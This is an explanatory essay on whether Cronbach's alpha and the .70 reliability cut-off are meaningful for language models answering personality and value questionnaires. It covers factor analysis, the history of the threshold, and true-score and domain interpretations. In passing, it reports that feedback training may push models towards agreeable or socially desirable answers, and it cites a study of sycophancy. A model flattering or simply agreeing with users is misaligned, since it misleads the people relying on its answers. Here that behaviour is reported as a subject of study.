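# Whether human reliability thresholds such as an alpha above .7 mean anything for language models

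## How a questionnaire measures a trait, and how a language model answers one

Psychologists use questionnaires to measure attributes such as extraversion or how much a person values security. The respondent rates a few dozen short statements, a scoring rule turns the ratings into numbers, and the researcher uses statistical checks to judge how far to trust those numbers. Researchers have recently given the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have often used the same checks. One popular check is Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when ratings of the statements on a scale vary together more closely across respondents. By convention, an alpha of .7 or more counts as good enough.

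Researchers disagree about what alpha means for a language model. Some read it as they would for people. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) applies the .70 threshold directly to models, and treats alphas of .68 and .41 for Meta's LLaMA-2 on two consumer-research scales as a sign of weaker consistency. *MindShift* (2025) cites alphas of around .8 on the MMPI, a long clinical personality inventory, as part of its case that the test is valid for language models. Others argue that even a high alpha doesn't mean what it would for people. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) obtained an average alpha of .92 from GPT-4 and concluded that nobody should interpret it, because the theory of personality behind the test did not fit GPT-4's answers. Researchers also disagree about low values, which may reflect noise, several simulated characters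 answering in turn, or the absence of anything to measure.

### Items, keys and traits

An item is one statement or question in a questionnaire, such as "I am someone who is outgoing, sociable." Respondents answer it on a rating scale, for example from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). A single item is weak evidence of a trait, since a person might agree with this one because last night's party went well. Psychologists therefore average the answers to several items on the same theme. They also call such a group of items a scale.

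Most personality scales include reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates less of the trait. On a neuroticism scale, for example, "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, while "I worry about things" is not. Before averaging the answers, researchers recode the reverse-keyed ones. On a five-point rating scale, they subtract each one from 6, so a 5 for "I keep my cool" becomes a 1. If they forget, the reverse-keyed items correlate negatively with the others and alpha falls sharply.

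The mixture guards against response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, or to pick one labelled option, regardless of the item's content. After recoding, a worried person who answers 5 to the first item and 1 to the second has two 5s, while a respondent who ticks 5 for everything has a 5 and a 1, which average to 3. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a reference sample in which human averages on five personality traits lie between 2.89 and 3.66, so a model that repeats one answer throughout can still look human on average.

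Psychologists assume that the answers reflect a latent trait, an unobserved property that varies between respondents and causes them to answer as they do. A construct is a broader idea, the theoretical attribute that a test's makers set out to measure. Extraversion is both. Socioeconomic status is a construct, but most researchers would not call it a latent trait because it is made up of income and schooling and does not cause them.

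Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is systematic rather than random error. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, lists three ways to check for it: repeating the test later, giving a reworded version, and seeing whether the items of one scale agree with each other. Alpha measures the last of these, called internal consistency. Validity is whether the test measures the construct at all, and a test can be reliable without being valid. Lin's example is a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which gives the same maximum reading every time but very little information about the water.

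Low reliability limits validity, but high reliability does not guarantee it. A score cannot correlate with an outside criterion more strongly than the square root of its own reliability, so a test with a reliability of .40 can reach a correlation of about .63 at best. On a strict causal view, which Lin takes from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and his co-authors, a test is valid only if the attribute exists in the respondent and changes in it produce changes in the score. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, question whether language models meet the first condition. A model will always generate some response, and anyone can compute a mean from its responses, whether or not the trait exists.

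### The one-factor model

A measurement model puts the supposed link between trait and answer into equations. The simplest one that matters for this dispute has a single trait, and the 2026 position paper by Sühr and colleagues uses it to explain what a personality score presupposes:

Xᵢ = aᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

For the item "is outgoing, sociable", Xᵢ is the respondent's answer, a number from 1 to 5, and ξ (xi) is her extraversion. ξ has no subscript because the same extraversion affects the answer to every item on the scale. Nobody can observe extraversion, so researchers usually fix its unit by giving it an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The intercept aᵢ is the expected answer from someone of average extraversion. The loading λᵢ is the number of points the expected answer rises when extraversion rises by one unit; formally, it is the covariance of Xᵢ and ξ divided by the variance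 of ξ. The error εᵢ is everything else that affects the answer, such as a misreading, a mood, or an odd association with the word "outgoing".

Suppose the intercept is 3.4 and the loading is 0.8. A woman one standard deviation above average on the trait should answer 3.4 + 0.8 = 4.2. She can only tick whole numbers and ticks 4, so her error on this item is −0.2. A statement about being quiet would have a negative loading before recoding and a positive one afterwards.

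The model becomes testable when there are at least several items and many respondents who differ from one another. If the errors on different items are unrelated, then any two items i and j can vary together only through ξ, and their covariance has to be

Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = λᵢλⱼVar(ξ)

Loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 thus imply a covariance of 0.48. Twelve extraversion items form 66 pairs, and the factor model has to account for all 66 covariances with only twelve loadings. It could easily fail, which makes it testable. Carrying the test over from people to language models also requires measurement invariance, which in its strong form means that the intercepts and loadings are the same in both populations.

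### Factor analysis and its fit indices

Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the covariances. In exploratory factor analysis, the researcher does not specify in advance which items belong together. The procedure searches for a small number of factors that would reproduce the observed covariances, and the researcher then inspects which items load on which factor, a pattern called the factor structure. When people take a well-made personality test, the items for each trait group together, with the extraversion items, for example, loading on one factor and hardly at all on the rest.

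Confirmatory factor analysis tests a hypothesis about which items load on which factors. The researcher fixes all other loadings at zero, estimates the remaining parameters, and uses fit indices to summarise how far the covariances implied by the model differ from those in the data. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much the model improves on a baseline in which the items are unrelated, and its best value is 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, so adding parameters does not by itself improve it, and its best value is 0. The usual cut-offs are a CFI of at least .95 and an RMSEA of at most .06.

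People often miss those cut-offs as well. In the human data that Sühr and colleagues used for comparison in 2023, a model with one factor per trait had an average CFI of .79 and an RMSEA of .13. Splitting each trait into three narrower facets (sociability, assertiveness and energy level for extraversion) improved these to .90 and .09, but the fit became acceptable or nearly acceptable only after a factor was added for the general tendency to agree. Peereboom and colleagues gave 365 British adults a different personality test and found a CFI of .75 and an RMSEA of .07. A poor fit index for a language model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what people score on the same test under the same factor model. Even when the fit is good, a common factor shows only that the items share some source of variation, not what that source is.

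### The questionnaires

Most of the evidence comes from tests of the Big Five personality traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The Big Five Inventory-2 (BFI-2) has 60 items, 12 per trait, and *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) describes it as dividing each trait into three facets. The IPIP-NEO draws on a public-domain pool of items, and its long version has 300 items, 60 per trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, chose it partly for its balance, with 33 neuroticism items forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed. The HEXACO-60 is based on a rival theory that adds a sixth dimension, honesty-humility, and has ten items per dimension. Its published alphas in human samples range from .73 to .80, so a respectable test of people can have alphas only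 just above the .7 threshold.

The standard instrument for measuring values is the Portrait Values Questionnaire of the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as goals that guide people across situations. An older version has 40 items for ten values. The revised version, the PVQ-RR, has 57 items, three for each of 19 values. One hedonism item, quoted in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025), is "It is important to him/her to have a good time." Each item describes a person to whom something is important, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to them. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses answers that 959 Americans gave in this way.

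All the portraits describe someone who holds the value, so reverse keying cannot catch a respondent who rates every portrait as similar to herself. Instead, researchers correct for this by subtracting her mean rating over all 57 items from her mean for each value (*AI and My Values*, 2026). If she averages 4.4 overall and 4.0 on hedonism, her hedonism score is −0.4, meaning she values pleasure less than she values most things.

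Schwartz's theory also arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as achievement and power, express compatible motives, and values on opposite sides conflict. The circle has two axes, one between openness to change and conservation and the other between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) uses this structure to compare models with people. Alpha cannot test the structure, because it concerns the items within one scale, whereas the theory predicts which scales should rise together and which should move apart. Alpha also depends on how much of the circle a scale covers. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports alphas of .86 to .93 among 100 people for the four broad regions at the ends of the axes, whereas a single value has only three items.

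### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. To get a rating, a researcher writes a prompt with the instruction, the item and the numbered options, and ends it with something like "Answer:". The model then assigns probabilities to "1", "2", "3" and so on, and to thousands of irrelevant tokens.

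Researchers can get a score from the model's token probabilities or from a token it generates. Sühr and colleagues used the probabilities for Llama 2, keeping those of the valid options and rescaling them to add up to 1. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they recorded the generated token and entered a 3, the neutral midpoint, whenever the output was not a valid option.

If the model generates its answer, the result depends on temperature, a setting that controls how far the choice of token may stray from the most probable one. Suppose options 1 to 5 have probabilities of 5, 5, 30, 45 and 15 per cent. At temperature 1, the software samples from those probabilities, so the answer is 4 a little under half the time. At 0.5, the share of 4s rises to about 63 per cent. At 0, the answer is always 4, and the data don't show that 3 was also fairly likely. Meyer and colleagues used temperature 0 to remove sampling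 noise. Peereboom and colleagues instead drew a random temperature between 0 and 1 for each of 401 administrations per model (an administration is one complete pass through a questionnaire). Raising the temperature does not always make answers more varied. Sühr and colleagues found that, without further changes to the prompt, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to most BFI-2 items at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.

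The next choice is what to include in the model's context window, the stretch of text it can take into account, since everything there affects the probabilities of its answers. Meyer's team put each item in a fresh chat in their main analysis, so that no answer could influence another. The alternative is to ask all the items in one chat, so that the model answers item 40 with the 39 earlier items and answers in its context. An argument for this is that people fill in questionnaires the same way. But Lin points out that a model then tends to continue the conversation coherently, so if an accident of wording produced the first answer, later answers that agree with it are not evidence of a trait.

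In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions and then gave them a task. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of going along with others' opinions, stated intention correlated with behaviour at .47 when both were measured in the same conversation. The correlation collapsed when the task came in a separate conversation.

Researchers can also give the model a persona, a character with its own attitudes and manner that the model enacts in its output. A persona prompt describes this character before the questions begin. Sühr and colleagues took 100 short descriptions from an existing dataset, including one of a vegan who works in marketing and practises yoga every day. Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, had GPT-4 write 310 biographies with names,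 hobbies and personality facts, and matched the occupations to the census of England and Wales. With personas, one model can produce a whole sample of respondents who differ. Whether their differences resemble those between people depends partly on who wrote the biographies.

A model with no persona prompt usually answers as an assistant because its developers have trained it to. It first learns to predict text of every kind. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and converse politely, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses that human raters prefer. Lin warns that this can teach a model to agree with items or give socially desirable answers, since raters like agreeable output. Meyer and colleagues doubt that such training explains the response bias in their data, where some models leaned towards the top of the scale and others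 towards the bottom.

Post-training may also fix some answers so that no persona changes them. Mercer's team asked their 310 characters to rate themselves on about 1,700 adjectives. Seven of the adjectives, including "homicidal", "sadistic" and "lewd", got the same answer from every character, which the team attributes largely to safety training. They had to drop all seven from the analysis because an item that every respondent answers the same way cannot correlate with anything else.

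## What an alpha above .7 certifies

Cronbach's alpha compares how much the items of a scale vary one by one with how much their total varies. If the items have nothing to do with each other, the variance of the total is simply the sum of the item variances. If people who rate one item high tend to rate the others high as well, their totals end up further from everyone else's, and the variance of the total exceeds that sum. For a scale of k items with total score S, the raw form of alpha is

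α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − ΣVar(Xᵢ)/Var(S))

ΣVar(Xᵢ)/Var(S) is the share of the total's variance that uncorrelated items would produce. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share due to covariances between items, and the factor k/(k − 1) makes alpha equal 1 when all k items are identical.

The psychometrician Klaas Sijtsma (2009), in *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness*, gives an example with six items, each with a variance of 0.25 and a covariance of 0.04 with every other item. The item variances add up to 1.5. Each of the 15 pairs counts twice in the variance of the total score, so the covariances contribute 30 × 0.04 = 1.2. The total's variance is therefore 2.7, and alpha is 6/5 × 1.2/2.7, or .53. Alpha can be negative if unrecoded reverse-keyed items make the average covariance negative.

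For the standardised form, the researcher first rescales every item to a variance of 1, which turns the covariances into correlations. If r is their mean, the variance of the total is k + k(k − 1)r, and the formula reduces to

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Scores usually sum or average the ratings without standardising them, and the raw form of alpha suits such scores. The two forms agree when all items have the same variance. The standardised form makes it easier to see what affects alpha, because it contains only the mean correlation between items and the number of items.

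### Length

A scale of 10 items with a mean correlation of .20 between items has an alpha of 2/2.8, or .71. A scale of 60 items with a mean correlation of only .04 has the same alpha (2.4/3.36). The longer scale passes the .7 threshold even though, at a correlation of .04, the answer to one item accounts for less than 0.2% of the variance in another.

The questionnaires that researchers give to language models differ in length by about this much. The table applies the standardised formula to four of them.

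| Scale | Items | Alpha if the mean correlation is .20 | Mean correlation needed for an alpha of .70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value on the PVQ-RR | 3 | .43 | .44 |
| One dimension of the HEXACO-60 | 10 | .71 | .19 |
| One trait on the BFI-2 | 12 | .75 | .16 |
| One trait on the long IPIP-NEO | 60 | .94 | .04 |

Even when their items are equally related, a short value scale can fall well below .7 while a long personality scale far exceeds it. Alphas of .43 for a model's values and .94 for its personality traits therefore wouldn't show that its values are less coherent.

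Averaging over more items cancels more of the random error, so if the errors are independent, a 60-item total is more repeatable than a 10-item one. But a high alpha doesn't show that the items are closely related. A 60-item scale can reach .7 with a mean correlation of only .04 between items, so any weak influence that most of the items share can be enough to put alpha above the threshold.

### Alpha as a lower bound

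Classical test theory, the framework behind alpha, defines a respondent's true score as the average she would get over infinitely many independent repetitions of the test. Reliability is the share of the variance in test scores that comes from differences in true scores. Alpha cannot exceed this share, and equals it only when the items' true scores differ by constants, which is never exactly the case for real items. A test with an alpha below .70 can therefore still have a reliability above .70.

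The gap between alpha and reliability can matter in practice. Sijtsma analysed eight items on how 828 people coped with the smell of a nearby factory. Alpha was .78, but the smallest reliability consistent with the data was .85. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, give the deliberately absurd example of adding up shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar level. The three are almost unrelated across adults, so alpha is near 0, but each would be much the same if measured again, so the sum's reliability is near 1.

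Other psychometricians object that alpha can also be too high, because the errors on different items may be correlated. Sijtsma and Pfadt reply that correlated errors contradict the assumptions used to derive the lower bound. The theorem still holds, then, but that is little help to a researcher who regards an influence shared by the items, such as a habit of agreeing, as error, because alpha counts it as consistency.

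### Where the .7 came from

Louis Guttman derived the formula for alpha in 1945, six years before Lee Cronbach's 1951 paper, which credited earlier authors at length. Psychologists at the time mostly estimated reliability by splitting a test in two and correlating the halves, but the result depended on how they split the test and which correction they then applied. Cronbach persuaded them that alpha solved both problems. In a passage quoted by Sijtsma, he called an internally consistent test "psychologically interpretable" but added that its items need not all be "factorially similar".

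Researchers usually credit the threshold to Jum Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory*. In *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, Lance, Butts and Michels (2006) found that Nunnally set different standards for different purposes. In the 1978 edition, he considered a reliability of .70 enough for early research, because using instruments with "only modest reliability" saves time and energy. He asked for .80 in basic research, and for important decisions about individuals he set a minimum of .90 and preferred .95. The figure for early research was the only one he changed from the first edition of 1967, where it was ".60 or .50".

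Nunnally set the higher standards because of the error in a single person's score. The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by √(1 − reliability). It is more than half a standard deviation at a reliability of .70 and almost a third at .90. Even at .90, he found it "frightening to think that any measurement error is permitted" when a great deal depends on the exact score.

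Lance and colleagues then looked at how researchers cited the book between 2000 and 2004 in 11 journals, mostly of organisational research. Of 90 citations, 40 were for the .70 cut-off. Nunnally had meant that cut-off for preliminary work, but only four of these citations concerned scale development or early research. Another 26 concerned basic or applied research, for which he had asked for at least .80. Lance and colleagues suspect that many authors copied the reference from one another without checking it. They also point out that Nunnally's passage on standards names no particular coefficient, so it does not set .70 as a standard for *alpha* specifically.

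Later authors added verbal grades. A widely used set, which many papers credit to George and Mallery, runs from "unacceptable" below .5 to "excellent" at .9 and above, with "acceptable" starting at .7. *Farmers’ knowledge, attitudes, and practices towards the adoption of hybrid rice production*, a survey in Bangladesh, cites these grades when reporting its own alphas. The grades don't depend on a scale's length or purpose, so the same cut-offs apply to a three-item scale in a pilot study and a 60-item scale for diagnosing patients.

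### One alpha, many structures

Sijtsma's main objection is that a high alpha cannot show that items "measure the same thing", though researchers often take it as evidence that they do. He supports this objection with two sets of artificial tests.

The first set has seven tests of six items each. In every test, a single factor accounts for everything the items share. From the first test to the last, the correlation between items falls from .60 to .04, and alpha falls from .90 to .20. A scale can therefore measure exactly one thing and still have a low alpha, if it measures that thing weakly.

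In the second set, alpha is .53 for all three tests. One is the six-item test worked out above, which has a single factor. Another has two unrelated groups of three items, and the third has three unrelated pairs. When the number of items and their variances are fixed, alpha depends only on the sum of the covariances, which Sijtsma made equal across the tests. When he doubled the length to 12 items and again kept the sum equal across the tests, alpha rose to .77, above the .70 threshold, whether the test had one, two or three factors.

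The 12-item case with three factors has the same layout as a trait scale on the BFI-2, which has four items for each facet. Suppose a model's answers about sociability, assertiveness and energy formed three clusters, with correlations of .80 within each cluster and zero between them. Alpha would be .77, even though the answers would not reveal a single trait of extraversion. Alpha misses the clusters because it uses only the average covariance between items, whereas the one-factor model has to reproduce every covariance. As Sijtsma and Pfadt explain, the differences among the covariances indicate how many factors there are.

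A long scale can have an alpha above .7 even if its items form unrelated clusters and correlate only modestly within each cluster. Cortina (1993) calculated alpha for scales made up of three independent dimensions. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* reports that, with correlations of .30 within each dimension, he found an alpha of .28 for six items and .64 for 18. The long IPIP-NEO measures each trait with six facets of ten items each. If the items correlated at .30 within a facet and not at all between facets, alpha would be .74. In people, the facets of a trait do correlate, but a researcher has to check the correlations to know that, because alpha would be above .7 either way.

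Psychometricians disagree about what to use instead of alpha. Sijtsma recommended the greatest lower bound, the smallest reliability that the observed covariances allow. Revelle and Zinbarg (2009), in *Coefficients Alpha, Beta, Omega, and the GLB*, preferred omega, a coefficient computed from a factor model. But they agreed with him that alpha is the wrong tool for judging how well a test measures one concept.

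### What the threshold licenses among people

In human research, an alpha above .70 is usually used to justify combining a respondent's answers into one score, then comparing groups on that score or correlating it with something else. Reliability matters for correlations because random error shrinks them. The expected correlation between two measures is the correlation between their true scores multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A true correlation of .50 therefore shows up as .35 if both measures have a reliability of .70, and as .40 if both have a reliability of .80. Nunnally set a lower standard for early work, accepting the greater loss in exchange for cheaper instruments.

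Combining the answers into one score needs more support than alpha can give. A psychologist who reports an alpha of .78 for a published extraversion scale can usually point to earlier studies in which people's answers had the expected factor structure and related as expected to other measures. Those studies provide most of the evidence that the scale measures extraversion, and her alpha is a routine check that it still works in a new sample. Sijtsma complains that researchers often assume a scale is valid because alpha is high, without presenting such evidence. The threshold was never meant to establish that a scale measures only one thing, that it measures the intended thing, or that it works for a different kind of respondent. A higher alpha is also not always better. *Coefficient Alpha*, a study of data from education, warns that very high values may come from near-duplicate items or from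 covering too little of the construct.

### The threshold in work on language models

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) tried to hold language models to the formal standards of human testing. They described earlier measurements of models' personalities as informal. They gave 18 models the long IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory, an older relative of the BFI-2, and varied short persona descriptions and instructions to simulate 1,250 respondents per model. They graded each scale's reliability using the familiar bands: unacceptable below .50, poor from .50 to .60, questionable from .60 to .70, acceptable from .70 to .80, good from .80 to .90, and excellent at .90 or above.

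The study required each scale to reach .70 on alpha and two other coefficients: Guttman's lambda-6, which uses the part of each item that the other items can predict, and McDonald's omega. The researchers noted that the number of items inflates alpha and biases lambda-6, and they included omega partly because they thought length did not affect it. But when all the items load equally on a single factor, omega equals alpha and so rises with length in the same way. For IPIP-NEO scales of 60 items, passing all three tests is therefore less demanding than it sounds.

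Serapio-García and colleagues wrote that high values on a coefficient such as alpha are "necessary but not sufficient" for showing complete reliability. Reliability also doesn't establish validity, since a model might answer agreeableness items consistently and still not behave agreeably in other tasks. The researchers therefore counted a trait as validly measured only if its scores also correlated with the matching scale of a second personality test, correlated less with the scales for other traits, and related to outside measures such as aggression or creativity roughly as they do in people.

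They considered conventional factor analysis unsuitable for their data, partly because they had reused the same personas across prompts, which left too little random variation between individuals. They still ran an exploratory factor analysis, "with great caution". For Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, whose reliability they had rated excellent, fewer than 45 per cent of the items loaded on the factor they would be expected to load on in people.

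## Whether a reliability coefficient presupposes a latent trait

Peereboom and colleagues hold that validity should come before reliability. In their view, the precision of a questionnaire means little without reason to believe that the trait exists and that the questionnaire measures it. If so, an "excellent" alpha such as Mixtral's cannot count for much until someone has made the case that a language model can have a personality trait at all. Written out as an argument, the reasoning has three premises:

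1. A threshold for alpha is informative about a score only under a measurement model.
2. A measurement model posits a latent trait that causes the answers.
3. Language models have no such trait.

Therefore, a threshold for alpha is not informative about a language model's scores.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Settling premise 3 requires evidence from language models. Premises 1 and 2 are about psychometrics, and psychologists were arguing about them long before language models were given questionnaires, and still are. *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024), a Replication Index blog post defending latent variables, complains that Revelle, an award-winning personality psychologist, had compared latent variables to the Easter bunny.

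### Computing alpha and interpreting it

Anyone can compute alpha for a table of numbers if it has at least two columns and the row totals differ. The formula uses variances and covariances and has no term for a trait. A meteorologist could compute alpha for a year of daily rainfall at twelve weather stations, and it would probably be high if the stations were close together. The result would correctly describe how far the twelve columns rise and fall together, and it would need no theory of measurement.

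Nunnally justified the thresholds of .70, .80 and .90 by how much correlations shrink because of error and how far error can shift one person's score. These reasons apply to alpha only if alpha indicates what share of the variance is free of random error, and that requires some model of how a score divides into a systematic part and a random part.

Premise 1 is therefore true if "measurement model" means any model that separates systematic from random variation, and only premise 2 is then in dispute. In the narrower and more usual sense, a measurement model has a latent trait in its equations by definition. Premise 2 would then be trivially true, but premise 1 would be doubtful, because there are ways to separate the two kinds of variation without mentioning a trait.

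### Equal loadings and independent errors

In the one-factor model, the trait ξ affects the answer to each item i in proportion to its loading λᵢ. If the errors are unrelated, the reliability of the total score S is

(Σλᵢ)²Var(ξ) / Var(S)

Alpha equals k² times the average covariance between different items, divided by Var(S), so it does not use the individual loadings. It gives the same result as the formula above when all the loadings are equal, a condition psychometricians call essential tau-equivalence. The items may still differ in their intercepts and error variances.

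Suppose that a scale has four items, each with a variance of 1, and that their loadings on a trait with a variance of 1 are .9, .9, .3 and .3. The loadings add up to 2.4, so the trait accounts for 2.4², or 5.76, of the total score's variance of 7.96. The reliability is therefore .72, but alpha is .66.

Some psychometricians conclude that alpha is useful only when the loadings are equal, which they rarely are. Sijtsma and Pfadt disagree, because a lower bound on reliability can still help someone judge whether a test is good enough. In *Rejoinder* (2021), they add that the choice of reliability method matters little if the test is soundly constructed.

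Correlated errors cause a different problem. Suppose ten forward-keyed items each have a variance of 1. A trait contributes .10 to the covariance of every pair, and a habit of agreeing, unrelated to the trait, contributes another .10. The correlation between any two items is then .20, and alpha is .71. The variance of the total score is 28, of which 10 comes from the trait, 10 from the habit and 8 from independent error. Alpha is the share that the trait and the habit contribute together (20/28), while the trait alone accounts for 36 per cent (10/28).

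Whether .71 is too high depends on what the researcher counts as error. It is exactly right as an estimate of how much of the variance is systematic, but twice what it should be as an estimate of how precisely the scale measures the trait. Researchers can test for unequal loadings and correlated errors, and *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research* (Zakariya, 2022) sets out steps for checking the conditions under which alpha is dependable. But these tests compare the data with a model, and the choice of model depends on what the researcher thinks a score is.

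### The realist case for a trait

The most thorough defence of premise 2 comes from Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. They distinguish the latent variable in the equations, which is a mathematical symbol, from the weighted sum of answers that a researcher computes. Researchers routinely call this sum an estimate of the latent variable. But they don't give IQ tests to estimate a symbol, so if the sum is an estimate, it must be an estimate of something in the world.

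One of their arguments starts from the possibility of measurement error. Suppose John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test. The latent variable model allows that Jane may be more intelligent, and can even give the probability of such a mistake. But ranking John above Jane can be a mistake only if there is a fact about who is more intelligent. Likewise, an estimate of a loading can be wrong only if the loading has a true value.

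They also argue against operationalism, the view that a concept means only the procedure used to measure it. On that view, a test with items a and b measures one thing and a test with items b and c measures another, because the procedures differ. It would then make no sense to ask whether a, b and c all measure the same thing, which is what a one-factor model is supposed to test. Adaptive testing, in which people get different questions but are scored on the same scale, would make no sense either.

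A third argument concerns the direction of causation. Models of socioeconomic status treat income and schooling as causes of status, since a pay rise changes a person's status and not the other way round. With a trait such as dominance, psychologists instead regress the answers on the trait. That choice is hard to justify unless they think that differences in dominance cause people to respond differently to "I would make a good military leader". *The Concept of Validity* (2004), published a year later by the same three authors, includes this causal requirement in its definition of a valid test.

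Borsboom and colleagues do not claim that a good fit proves a trait exists. They cite a 1978 demonstration in which people tossed coins and the researcher treated each toss as the answer to an item. The data perfectly fit the Rasch model, a standard latent variable model for items with two possible answers. Covariances also can't show whether a latent variable is a continuous trait or a set of types. A model with five continuous traits can imply the same means, variances and covariances as a model with six distinct types of person, so on that evidence the Big Five are indistinguishable from a "Big Six" of personality types. So a perfect fit for a language model wouldn't refute premise 3.

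These arguments are persuasive about latent variable models. A researcher who fits a one-factor model to extraversion items and reports the result as someone's estimated extraversion is committed to the existence of extraversion. But she can compute and interpret alpha without fitting such a model. Premise 2 also requires that alpha have no other interpretation, and psychometricians have at least two others.

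### True scores and the brainwashed Mr Brown

Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick gave classical test theory its standard form in a 1968 textbook. They defined a true score as a person's average score over repetitions of the test, and error as the difference between that average and the person's actual score, so error averages zero by definition. Neither definition refers to a trait or a cause, so even the sum of a person's shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar has a true score.

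Despite its name, a true score is the average result that a test would give a person, which need not equal the person's actual value on the attribute being tested. Suppose that a test for Alzheimer's disease gives a positive result to 80 per cent of patients who have the disease and to 30 per cent of those who don't. If a positive result counts as 1 and a negative result as 0, a patient with the disease has a true score of .80 and a patient without it has a true score of .30, even though the disease itself is either present or absent.

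This definition is difficult to apply because people who repeat a questionnaire remember their answers, get bored and change their minds, so the results aren't independent. Lord and Novick therefore borrowed a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, "washes his brains", and asks again. Mr Brown is undecided, so he sometimes answers yes and sometimes no. After many rounds, the proportion of yeses is his true score. The same problem arises between the items of a single questionnaire if they are supposed to be repeated measurements of one property. *Scale validation in applied health research* says that the items could be identical replications only if respondents returned to their original state after every answer.

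For people, this is fantasy. For a language model it comes close to a description of normal procedure. A researcher who puts a question in a fresh context leaves the model with no trace of having answered it before. As long as the developer hasn't changed the model or the software around it, every repetition starts from the same state, and she can run a thousand of them in an afternoon. (If she asks all the items in one chat, the model starts afresh only at the next administration.)

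A researcher with access to the token probabilities can calculate a model's true score on an item without repeating the item. If a model gives options 1 to 5 probabilities of 5, 5, 30, 45 and 15 per cent, its true score at temperature 1 is the probability-weighted average, 3.6, and its error variance is 0.94. At temperature 0, the model always answers 4, so its true score is 4 and there is no error. The true score is therefore a property of the combination of model, prompt and settings, and a researcher who reports it has to report all three.

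Classical test theory thus suits language models better than it suits people, at least in this respect. But the main objection to the theory applies to both. In *Latent variables* (2009), Borsboom argues that it doesn't adequately represent the attribute a test is meant to measure, because the true score is an operationalist concept, defined by the items of a particular test. Two extraversion questionnaires therefore have different true scores, and the theory can't express the idea that both measure extraversion. A researcher who knows that a model's true score on "is outgoing, sociable" is exactly 3.6 can predict its average answer to that item under those settings, but that knowledge gives her no reason to expect any particular answer to "is talkative".

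A true score by itself also does not yield a reliability. Reliability depends on how much true scores differ between respondents, so it is zero when there is only one respondent, however precisely the researcher knows that respondent's true score. If a researcher ran the same prompt a thousand times on one model at temperature 1, the scores would vary a lot, but all of that variation would be error.

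### Items as a sample from a domain

In 1951, Cronbach also described alpha as an estimate of how strongly two tests would correlate if a researcher picked the items for each at random from a pool of similar ones. He and his colleagues later developed this idea into generalizability theory, which treats the items on a test as a sample from a larger domain and uses them to estimate the average score a respondent would get over the whole domain.

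A person's vocabulary, for example, is the share of the words in a dictionary that she knows. An examiner who tests her on 50 words picked at random can estimate that share and the likely error of the estimate. He doesn't have to assume that a trait of "vocabulary" caused her to know *plinth* and not *corbel*. Even without that assumption, her score is informative about words that weren't on the test.

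In the simplest design, every respondent answers the same k items. Let σ²ₚ be the variance between respondents in their domain averages, and σ²ᵣ the variance that remains after removing the average differences between respondents and between items. The generalizability coefficient is

σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²ᵣ/k)

If σ²ₚ is .20, σ²ᵣ is .80 and there are ten items, the coefficient is .20/.28, or .71. Alpha for ten items with a mean correlation of .20 is also .71, because alpha is a consistent estimator of this coefficient. The items do not need equal loadings, because choosing them at random replaces the assumption that they are interchangeable.

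The two interpretations differ on what alpha estimates. Sijtsma and Pfadt treat it as a lower bound on the reliability of one fixed test. *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities*, a reply to them, quotes a late article in which Cronbach rejected that description. He considered alpha an almost unbiased estimate of the reliability of a whole family of tests, which was the reliability he cared about, and wrote that it ran only "a trifle lower than the desired value". The reply also cautions that it isn't clear how large the errors from sampling items can be, or how they depend on the number of dimensions in the item pool.

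The weakness of the domain account is that personality and value items are rarely drawn at random, since no list of all possible items exists. Test makers write items and tend to keep those that correlate well with each other, so alpha may be higher for the published items than for a fresh set on the same theme. The PVQ-RR has only three items per value, which is a particularly small sample of whatever domain they represent. Still, the account leads to a prediction that researchers can test without settling whether extraversion exists. If alpha is high, the same respondents should score in roughly the same order on new items on the same theme.

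### Correlated items without a common cause

The true-score and domain accounts don't explain why items correlate. Psychologists have proposed causal theories that explain the correlations without a single underlying trait. Two of the best known come from research on intelligence, where people who score well on one test tend to score well on very different ones. Charles Spearman attributed this pattern to a single general factor in 1904.

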